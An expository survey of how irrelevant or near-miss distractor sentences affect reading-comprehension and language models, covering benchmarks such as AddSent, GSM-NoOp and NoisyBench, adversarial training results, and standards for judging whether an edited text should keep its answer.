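One question in "Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the passage gives the answer as Prague. The sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer the question, though it would contradict the passage. The added sentence, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", does not answer it, because the person and the year are different. A model that now answers "Chicago" has treated the added sentence as if it meant the same as the sentence about Tesla. This failure to notice a change of meaning is called overstability.

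AddSent can expose overstability, which typos and contractions can't, because the passage contains both the true statement and a near miss, and the model has to choose between them. When a random sentence changes the answer, the model is oversensitive, because it is reacting to text it should have ignored. Combining the two kinds of distractor into one failure rate would mix these opposite faults. Jia and Liang's account fits AddAny's failures less well, since a string of gibberish has no meaning for the model to confuse with that of the question.

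### Where to put the sentence

Jia and Liang always added the sentence at the end of the passage, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". The beginning would also have been fairly safe, but readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic. The middle is riskier because a new sentence can come between a pronoun and the name it refers to. For example, if "Hartley designed a pump in Wales" is inserted between the sentences "Newcomen built the engine in 1712" and "He sold it to a mine", "he" seems to mean Hartley and "it" the pump. The question "Who sold the engine?" then no longer has a clear answer.

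The end of the passage is therefore the safest place to add an irrelevant sentence without changing the correct answer. But a model can pass the test by never taking an answer from the last sentence, and models learn to do this when the irrelevant sentence always comes last in their training examples.

### Training on AddSent

The obvious remedy is to train a model on passages with distractors. Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to every SQuAD training example, without crowdworkers because of the cost, and trained BiDAF from scratch on these and the original examples. They also built a second test, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table gives BiDAF's F1.

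| Test | Trained on SQuAD alone | Trained with AddSent sentences as well |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training seemed to have almost solved the problem on AddSent, but the same model did nearly as badly on AddSentMod as one without the training, even though the two tests are about equally easy for a human reader. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

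### Varying the sentences in training

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) replied that the training had failed because the examples were too uniform. Their program, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random position in the passage. It also draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so a model can't identify the distractor by a particular name.

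The model was a stronger version of BiDAF, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. Edited passages made up 20% of the examples in the two training sets with distractors. The table gives F1 scores. In the tests with added sentences, each question is scored on the version of the passage where the model does worst, as in AddSent.

| Test | Trained on SQuAD alone | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
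|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Sentence at the end (AddSent) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Sentence at the beginning | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Sentence at a random position | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| Beginning, with new fake answers (AddSentMod) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 77.5 wherever the irrelevant sentence appeared, and lost only about one point on ordinary questions. The model trained on AddSent scored 2.6 points higher on AddSent itself but much lower on the other three tests with irrelevant sentences, so testing only on AddSent would have favored the less robust model.

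These results also separate the effects of the two changes that Jia and Liang made together. Moving the sentence to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and new fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore by far the more important clue for that model. Position made almost no difference to the model trained on SQuAD alone, which scored between 40 and 43 on all four tests with distractors.

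Wang and Bansal offer a simple account of how a model could learn this clue. Let X be the distractor's position in the training passages counted from the front, and Y its position counted from the back, with 0 for the last sentence. In a new passage of n sentences, they estimate how strongly the model suspects sentence number a by

P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

If the distractor always comes last in training, the model learns to treat the last sentence of every passage as a likely distractor. Placing the distractor at random makes every position almost equally likely, so the model has to find some other way to recognize it.

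They checked this account by training one model with the distractor always as the sixth sentence, which is often at or near the end because typical SQuAD passages are short. As they predicted, this model scored higher with the distractor at the end (77.73) than at the beginning (64.42). A model trained with the distractor as the third sentence showed a much smaller difference, 75.47 against 72.79.

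Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word in the question or passage, showing whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of that word. With AddSentDiverse training, these inputs raised F1 on AddSent from 76.95 to 78.91 and restored the point lost on ordinary questions. Without the training, they also raised F1 on AddSent by about two points, from 42.45 to 44.60, so the results don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the inputs make a model more robust only in combination with such training.

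Of the improved model's remaining errors on AddSent, 63.7% were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence. In another 33.3%, the model took its answer from the added sentence. Some of these sentences were malformed and did answer the question, so the model was not always at fault.

The training clearly worked against AddSent's method, and it worked because the added sentences varied. It is less clear that the model learned to recognize near misses in general, because all four tests with distractors build their sentences as the training did, by altering the question and turning it into a statement. A near miss that a person had written in different words would be a better test. Later student projects have followed up parts of this work. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) shuffles the sentences of the edited passages to check whether a retrained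 model merely ignores the end of the passage, although shuffling can also break the links between pronouns and names. *Power in Numbers* (2024) uses GPT-3.5 to write five near misses for each question, which removes the need for hand-written rules.

### Later models

Later models handle near misses better than those of 2017 but still lose many points. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT-large. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested five of OpenAI's language models on SQuAD questions edited with AddSentDiverse. The two in the table below answered all 9,292 questions, and the other three answered samples of 100 or 1,000. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a university course project, tested two versions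 of ELECTRA, a small relative of BERT. The table shows some of the three papers' results, all from models that were not trained on distractors.

| Model | Measure | Test | No added sentence | With added sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | F1 | AddSent | 91.4 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
| BERT-large | F1 | AddOneSent | 91.4 | 71.1 | 20.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | F1 | AddSentDiverse | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 |
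| gpt-3.5-turbo | F1 | AddSentDiverse | 80.7 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| ELECTRA-small | Exact match | AddSent | 78.2 | 54.0 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | Exact match | AddSent | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 |

BERT-large lost an average of 20.3 points on AddOneSent's near misses, so at least 20.3% of its answers changed. CheckList found that random sentences changed less than half as many, 9.8%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different copies of BERT-large and different questions, but the gap is wide enough that near misses are probably much more harmful than random sentences.

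Yang and colleagues tried another kind of adversarial training, which makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. It raised BERT-large's F1 by 1.0 on ordinary questions, 2.5 on AddSent and 1.4 on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues attribute most of these gains to the model being better overall, and conclude that the method does little to protect the model against added sentences.

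The GPT-3.5 scores come from prompts with three worked examples. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 55.3 on the unedited questions, largely because it replied in full sentences, which F1 penalizes even when they contain the right answer. The examples corrected much of this, so the 22.7-point loss measured with them is more informative than the low scores without them. Ye and colleagues found little improvement in robustness from one generation of these models to the next. A human score on the same 9,292 questions would show how much of the loss comes from malformed sentences.

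Models trained on distractors score much higher on AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh raised ELECTRA-base's exact match from 68.9 to 88.4 by adding AddSent examples to its training data, and to 89.9 by also training it to rank the right name above others of the same type. They say this closed 94.9% of the gap between edited and ordinary questions. But they both trained and tested on AddSent, so the model may have learned the same shortcuts as Jia and Liang's BiDAF. A test like AddSentMod would have shown whether it had.

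ELECTRA's scores should also be read with caution because Jia and Liang built AddSent from 1,000 questions in SQuAD's development set. If the 1,779 AddSent examples used to train ELECTRA came from that set, the model had been trained on some of the development questions before the test. This would help explain why its score on ordinary questions rose from 85.5 to 90.0. ELECTRA-small, trained on the same mixture, gained 12.6 points on AddSent but lost 15.3 on ordinary questions.

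Few recent large language models have published scores on these tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models, which have up to 405 billion parameters, did substantially worse on SQuAD questions with adversarial sentences than on ordinary ones. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found a similar effect on questions that require facts from several places, where four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. In *EXCISE* (2026), which covers medical questions, carefully selected distractors hurt the performance of two small language models more than random ones did. None of these results shows how the strongest models of 2026 would do on AddSent. If one of them scored high, it would also need to be tested on new sentences, because SQuAD and AddSent have been public for years and may be in its training data.

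## Irrelevant text in questions put to large language models

Most of the models tested on AddSent could only copy a phrase from the passage, so an added sentence caused errors by changing which phrase they chose. A large language model writes its own answer and often writes out its reasoning first. An irrelevant fact can then cause a mistake in an early step that makes the answer wrong, even if the fact never appears in the answer.

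In one math problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8.00 and last two months each, so she needs six bars a year and will spend $48.00. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a sentence about Maria's neighbor, who buys new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. A language model then gave three different wrong answers, depending on how it had to solve the problem. Reasoning in ordinary sentences, it multiplied $8.00 by 12 and got $96.00. When it had to split the problem into smaller questions, it calculated what Maria spends every 10 months and ended with $960.00. When it wrote a short program, it multiplied 2 by 12 instead of dividing 12 by 2, and got $192.00. Only the $960.00 answer uses the neighbor's 10 months, so the added sentence apparently disrupted the other two calculations without supplying a number.

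### Retrieved passages

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages that best match the question. Some of these are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. Since that was always the right reply, they defined the distracting effect as the probability of any other:

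DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. They placed one distractor next to a passage that contained the answer and asked seven models questions from Natural Questions. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers with the answer passage alone, and the percentage points it lost when a distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

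| Model | Correct with the answer passage alone | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered the models' scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and weak ones by 0.5 to 5.4. The three smallest models lost the most, but Llama-3.3-70B lost only slightly less than Llama-3.1-8B.

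In one example, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A weak distractor about other Willie Nelson songs in films caused no error. The hard distractor describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. This is another example of overstability, because the model treated a denial as an assertion.

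Some hard distractors are less plainly irrelevant. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write passages that offer a wrong answer as a possibility, such as a way the pyramids "may have been built". A reader who also has the passage with the correct answer should still prefer its firm statement to the tentative one, but has to weigh two rival claims. Which distractors are hard also depends on the model, since a passage can score 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The test therefore targets each model's weak points, as AddSent does. Even so, passages that were more distracting for one model were generally more distracting for the others.

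Better search software can make the problem worse. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second program to re-rank the search results, the irrelevant passages near the top became more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage that ranks highly because it resembles an answer will often mislead the model.

Related text without the answer can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of asking Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top continuations included "love" and "football". After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be the name of a language.

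### Random and purpose-written distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters that answered directly. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models that reason at length before answering. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds to a question either a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. The table gives scores on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages.

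| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Distractor written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

Distractors that resemble the question are usually more harmful, but there are exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on clean questions and was barely affected by random text, but it lost 49.9 points with purpose-written distractors. DeepSeek-R1, however, lost about as much with a random document as with a purpose-written one. On another set of multi-passage questions, it scored 41.0 with random documents and 63.3 with purpose-written distractors.

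Lee and colleagues report performance drops of "up to 80%", which overstates the typical loss. The figure comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose harmonic mean over eleven tests fell from 32.4 to 6.3. A single very low score can sharply lower a harmonic mean, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same scores fell from about 48 to 27, a drop of 45%.

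### Word problems with an added sentence

In a word problem, the tester can tell which numbers the solution needs. Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC benchmark by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems that their models could solve. The sentence could be on or off the topic, mention a relative of someone in the problem or a stranger, and contain a number similar in size to those in the problem or very different. In a problem about Jeanne's tickets for fairground rides, for example, the added sentence might be "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day."

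Adding one irrelevant sentence to a problem lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 95.0% to 72.4%. The model solved 80.7% of problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy also fell more when the sentence used names from the problem, while the size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

Shi and colleagues also found that the model answered every version correctly for only 6% of the 100 problems. This measure is very strict, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem and one wrong answer meant the model failed that problem.

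### The five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy stayed close to the original when only the names of people, places, foods and the like changed, but it fell further and varied more between versions when the numbers changed. Changing a number usually changes the answer, so these are answer-tracking edits, which also did more harm than ordinary invariance edits in *MemoReason*'s reasoning questions. The drop from GSM8K to the new versions may be partly chance, since Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it is not statistically significant under the assumptions of critics who prefer a different test.

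Their second set, GSM-NoOp, reduced accuracy much more. It adds a clause to each problem that seems to matter but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the 88, although their size doesn't affect the count, and answered 185. The rest of their arithmetic was correct.

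The table gives accuracy for some of the models of 2024. Both columns use problems with changed names and numbers.

| Model | Without the added clause | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed some models eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause. The solutions contained every step the models needed, but the accuracy of several models hardly changed. They conclude that language models imitate solutions from their training data, where almost every number in a problem has a use, rather than reason formally.

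### Whether the added clause is irrelevant

Another explanation is that the models interpreted the question reasonably. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. If someone mentions that five kiwis were small, the listener may therefore infer that those five don't count, perhaps because they are too small to sell.

*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post, makes this objection and describes an informal trial. The blogger told ChatGPT that the kiwi problem came from an intelligence test, and that such tests may include irrelevant information intended to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190. This fits the objection, but it is one answer to one problem, and a model with no grasp of conversation might also benefit from a warning about irrelevant information.

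*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger test. Mirzadeh's team had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the problems, and the accuracy losses were about as large as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 (12.4%). On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

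Some of the rejected clauses were clearly invalid edits, such as one that reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which changes his total. GPT-5.5 also rejected clauses that were less clearly invalid, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader could ignore if the question is about today's price. The approved clauses include a discount for buying at least 50 anchors in a problem about a smaller purchase. A model has to check the condition to see that the discount doesn't apply, so the remaining problems were not all trivial.

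The experiment's main weakness is that language models judged the clauses. If GPT-5.5 labels a clause ambiguous whenever it would use that clause in its own solution, the filter removes the problems on which similar models fail. A second audit, by Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and its agreement with the first was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy losses stayed near zero under either audit, which makes the result less dependent on one model's judgments, but people still need to judge the clauses. The sample is also small. With 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about two points, so the experiment could miss a real loss of a few points.

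The objection is stronger for some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems than for others. In one, Liam buys school supplies that "now cost" $291 in total, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Even if a reader expects the remark to be relevant, last year's prices are no reason to pay less today. The kiwi problem is weaker evidence of a model's failure, although 190 is still the better answer because the small kiwis should be counted too.

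Neither the original GSM-NoOp paper nor the 2026 rerun reports human scores, although Jia and Liang did test people on AddSent. Related evidence suggests that people would make some of the same mistakes as the models. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that people and weaker language models both had particular trouble with questions that invite a plausible inference. A human score on GSM-NoOp would show how much of the 2024 drop in accuracy was specific to models.

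The same doubt applies to NoisyBench. A language model wrote its distractors, and a filter intended to catch those that help with the problem removed only 2.7% of the examples. A distractor that a sensible reader could take as a correction or a rival answer might pass this filter, so some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.9-point loss on MuSiQue may come from invalid edits.

### Distractors with a known structure

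*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the dispute over relevance by building problems from a network of quantities. Its program first finds the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds others that the chain doesn't depend on, and finally turns the whole network into sentences.

For example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. Arts Campus then has 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 Meat Markets. The problem also gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on Engineering Campus, which the solution doesn't need. To keep numbers small, the benchmark uses only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1.

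One study varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15 and the number of necessary steps from 2 to 5, with 100 problems for each combination. In five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta produced fully correct working 43% of the time with 1 distractor and 19% with 15. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 26% to 2%. Adding distractors reduced accuracy more in problems with longer solutions.

These scores understate how well the models answered, because a solution fails if it contains any unnecessary quantity, even one the model calculates correctly and never uses. Yang and colleagues found that the final answers remained correct much more often than the working. But with only five possible answers, a guess is right about 20% of the time, so some of those correct answers may have been luck. Comparing only final answers would miss that distractors often entered the reasoning without changing the result.

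### Longer reasoning, instructions and training

Models that reason at length tend to lose less accuracy to distractors than models that don't, but they still lose some. *DAGGER* (2026) compares the two kinds on word problems. Among models that wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost the most, falling 40.7 points from 53.7% to 13.0%. The specialized reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and wrote about five times as much text. Quantities belonging to a related person or thing caused the most errors, much as the relatives' names did in GSM-IC.

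In NoisyBench, purpose-written distractors lowered models' scores on competition mathematics by very different amounts. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4%, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to 90.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.7% to 83.2%. The problems come from the 2025 AIME exams, which have only 30 in total, so the two smaller losses amount to about one problem each.

Lee and colleagues also report that, when distractors are present, accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. The length itself may not cause the errors, since models also write more on harder problems. Still, a long answer doesn't guarantee that the model has filtered out the distractor.

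The newest models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, handled the approved clauses in school arithmetic almost perfectly. The results on retrieved passages are older and less favorable. The strongest model tested on those passages was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail on them.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant facts is easy but unreliable. In GSM-IC, adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. Taking the most common of 20 answers to each problem worked better, raising accuracy to 88.1%. On football questions with long passages, the instruction added only 1.5 points. In NoisyBench, a protective prompt changed the average score of Qwen3-4B, a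 small open model, by between −6.2% and +2.0%, depending on the distractor.

Training has helped more, though the gains depend on the task. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with many distractors made a model more robust, even on problems unlike those in its training. Lee and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for identifying the useful information in its reasoning, which raised its average score with purpose-written distractors from 24.6 to 33.4. On MuSiQue, the score rose only from 17.5 to 20.5.

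Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on their most distracting passages. This raised accuracy by 5.0 to 17.2 points over training on ordinary search results when no passage contained the answer to a question. When a passage did contain the answer, as in an invariance test, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than it did after training on ordinary search results.

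## Deciding whether an edited text should keep its answer

An invariance test counts every changed answer as an error by the model, which is fair only if the edit was valid. The disputes over the five small kiwis and the renamed TriviaQA passages were both about whether a careful reader would still give the expected answer. A test may contain thousands of edited texts, so testers need a standard for valid edits and a practical way to apply it to all of them.

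Jia and Liang set two requirements for a program that turns a passage, question and answer into new ones. A person who reads the new passage must judge the new answer correct, so that a different answer from the model is a mistake. The new example must also be "close" to the original, so that the mistake can be attributed to the edit. If the program swapped in a whole new passage and question, a wrong answer would show only that the new question is hard for the model.

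### Meaning and answers

An edited text can meet both requirements even if its meaning changes. Suppose a passage reads "Newcomen sold the engine to a mine for £300", and a program changes the price to £900. The passage now makes a different claim, but the answer to "Who sold the engine?" is still "Newcomen". The same edit is invalid for the question "How much did the mine pay?" if the tester still expects "£300".

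Even removing two commas can change the correct answer. "The miners, who were tired, went home" means that all the miners went home. Without the commas, it suggests that only the tired ones did. Stripping punctuation therefore changes the answer to "Did all the miners go home?" but not the answer to "Where did the tired miners go?"

An edit can change the correct answer even when it preserves the text's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that distinguishes modern English from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Similarly, replacing a word in a reading comprehension passage with a synonym can change the answer to a question such as "What word does the writer use for the engine?"

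Let A(p, q) be the set of answers that a careful reader of passage p would accept for question q. Two passages p and p′ are fully equivalent if

A(p, q) = A(p′, q) for every question q

An invariance test only requires the original and edited passages to give the same answer to the question it asks. Many edited passages are near-equivalent to the original, meaning some question would get different answers from the two versions, but perhaps not the question in the test. This narrower requirement helps testers a great deal, because Jia and Liang consider reliable automatic paraphrasing difficult and point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

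The first requirement is slightly too weak if taken literally. Suppose the passage says that Newcomen built the engine, and a program adds "Hartley built it with him". A reader would still accept "Newcomen" as an answer to "Who built the engine?", but would now also accept "Newcomen and Hartley". If a question has one right answer, the tester must also check that the edit hasn't made another answer acceptable. AddSent leaves the passage alone if it finds no word of the question to change, because the distractor would then offer a second answer to the real question.

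### Four expectations

What the tester expects depends on the kind of edit. In the table, f is the model, x is the original question with its passage, x′ is the edited version, σ is a renaming, and s is a sentence added to passage p.

| Expectation | Example of an edit | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | "What is" becomes "what's" | f(x′) = f(x) |
| The renamed answer | "Newcomen" becomes "Hartley" everywhere | f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x)) |
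| The same answer despite added text | A sentence about another machine joins the passage | f(p + s, q) = f(p, q) |
| A change within a tolerance | A neutral word in a tweet becomes another neutral word | The output moves by no more than a set amount |

Each expectation needs a different check. After a contraction or a typo, the checker compares two wordings of the same text. After a renaming, the checker must confirm that the program replaced every mention of the old name and that the expected answer uses the same new name.

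A checker who asks whether the two passages mean the same will wrongly reject harmless added sentences, because the longer passage always contains something the original did not. The checker should instead ask whether the new sentence contradicts the answer or provides another possible answer. Jia and Liang call a sentence that does not contradict the answer "compatible". In one of their examples, the question is "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the added sentence is "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The sentence is compatible because it doesn't mention Kenya, but the model took its answer, "corruption", from it.

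### Tolerances

A tolerance is useful when an edit might reasonably change the output slightly. One CheckList edit changes a tweet from "should I be concerned that I'm about to fly" to "should I be concerned when I'm about to fly". The two mean nearly the same thing, but a model could reasonably score one as slightly more negative.

In the sentiment tests, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.53 to 0.48, the label becomes "negative", but the model passes because the shift is only 0.05. If the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the model fails. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model passes because the label is still "positive".

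A tester can't apply this tolerance to the SQuAD answers that Ribeiro and colleagues released, because the files contain only the wording. Many of the models compute a probability for each possible answer, which AddAny relies on, but nobody can recover those probabilities from the stored answers. The 11.6% failure rate for letter swaps therefore probably includes some answers that only gained or lost a harmless word.

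A tester might instead set a minimum F1 between the two answers, but no threshold works for every question. "Monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" have an F1 of 0.67, the same as "7 million tons" and "5 million tons", so any threshold that allows the added words also allows the different number.

When a model copies its answers from the passage, a better test is whether the positions of the two answers overlap. The shorter monsoon phrase lies inside the longer one, while the two numbers come from different parts of the passage. If the model writes its own answers, there are no positions to compare, so a person or another model has to check whether the answers agree.

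### Rules in the editing program

The simplest safeguard is a rule that stops the program from making risky edits. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) built such rules into an audit of decision models, which return a probability for each of several options instead of writing text. They decide, for example, whether a statement follows from a text or how urgently a patient needs care.

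Delaunay's program puts typos only in content words of at least three letters and never alters negation words such as "not", "no", "never" and "without". It also adds irrelevant sentences, but only ones that share no content word with the statement the model has to judge. A third edit removes punctuation and capital letters.

The negation rule prevents one serious kind of error, but it can't make every typo valid. A substituted letter can still turn "The water was hot" into "The water was not". Stripping punctuation can also change the meaning of medical notes. Some of Delaunay's invented patients have a blood pressure of 68/40, and a program that deleted the slash would turn it into 6840.

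Requiring added sentences to share no content words with the question makes them less likely to change the correct answer, but it also makes the test easier. Near misses distract a model because they share words with the question, so the rule excludes the kind of distractor AddSent was designed to create. In Delaunay's tests, added sentences changed calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, by no more than 0.05. This is reassuring about irrelevant text but is little evidence about near misses. The rule can also allow a sentence that changes the correct answer. For example, "Everyone was awake" shares no content word with "A man is sleeping" but contradicts it.

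Typos did more harm. When the program altered 20% of the content words in e-SNLI, a set of statements to check against short texts, the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters), changed 17% of its choices and lost 10 points of accuracy. Two larger models changed 8.3% of their choices, and a third, Nimble-9B, changed 5.0%.

Delaunay also made two changes that leave the text alone, so there is little doubt that the answer should stay the same. One was reordering the answer options. Tev1-0.8B then changed 11.1% of its choices, while the larger Clef-Flash-9B changed none.

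The other was to ask two questions about the same text in one request. Tev1-0.8B changed 22.4% of its yes-or-no answers when a related question came first. It changed only 0.9% when the extra question was "Is the text written in English?", so the length of the request was not the main problem. The text stayed the same, so a human reader would have had no reason to change any of these answers.

### People who compare the two texts

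Rules can't catch every bad edit, so many testers ask people to compare the edited text with the original. The result depends on the question they ask. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until a model changes its output. In the paper's own evaluation, judges rated each edited sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar, or ambiguous.

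Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), and proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of a similar program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

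These are averages, so we can't tell from them what share of the edits people rejected. A score of 3.28 could mean that people were unsure about most of the edits, or that they approved of many and firmly rejected the rest. The ratings also measure meaning, not whether the right output stayed the same. A clumsy synonym can change a film review's meaning without changing whether the review is favourable.

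Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The new version accepted a synonym only if two automatic scores, one for the swapped words and one for the whole sentence, met thresholds chosen to match human judgements of preserved meaning. It also rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows the human ratings and how often the program changed BERT's output.

| Texts | Rating before | Rating after | Outputs changed before | Outputs changed after |
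|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The original success rates of 85% to 93% clearly overstated how easily a change of wording could mislead BERT. But the drop of more than 70 points doesn't mean that 70% of the original edits were invalid, because stricter limits also block some good synonyms and leave the program fewer ways to succeed. Some of the remaining failures look genuine. For example, BERT judged "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but positive when "film" became "films".

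Different limits can also make one test look harsher than another. In earlier work, TextFooler had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

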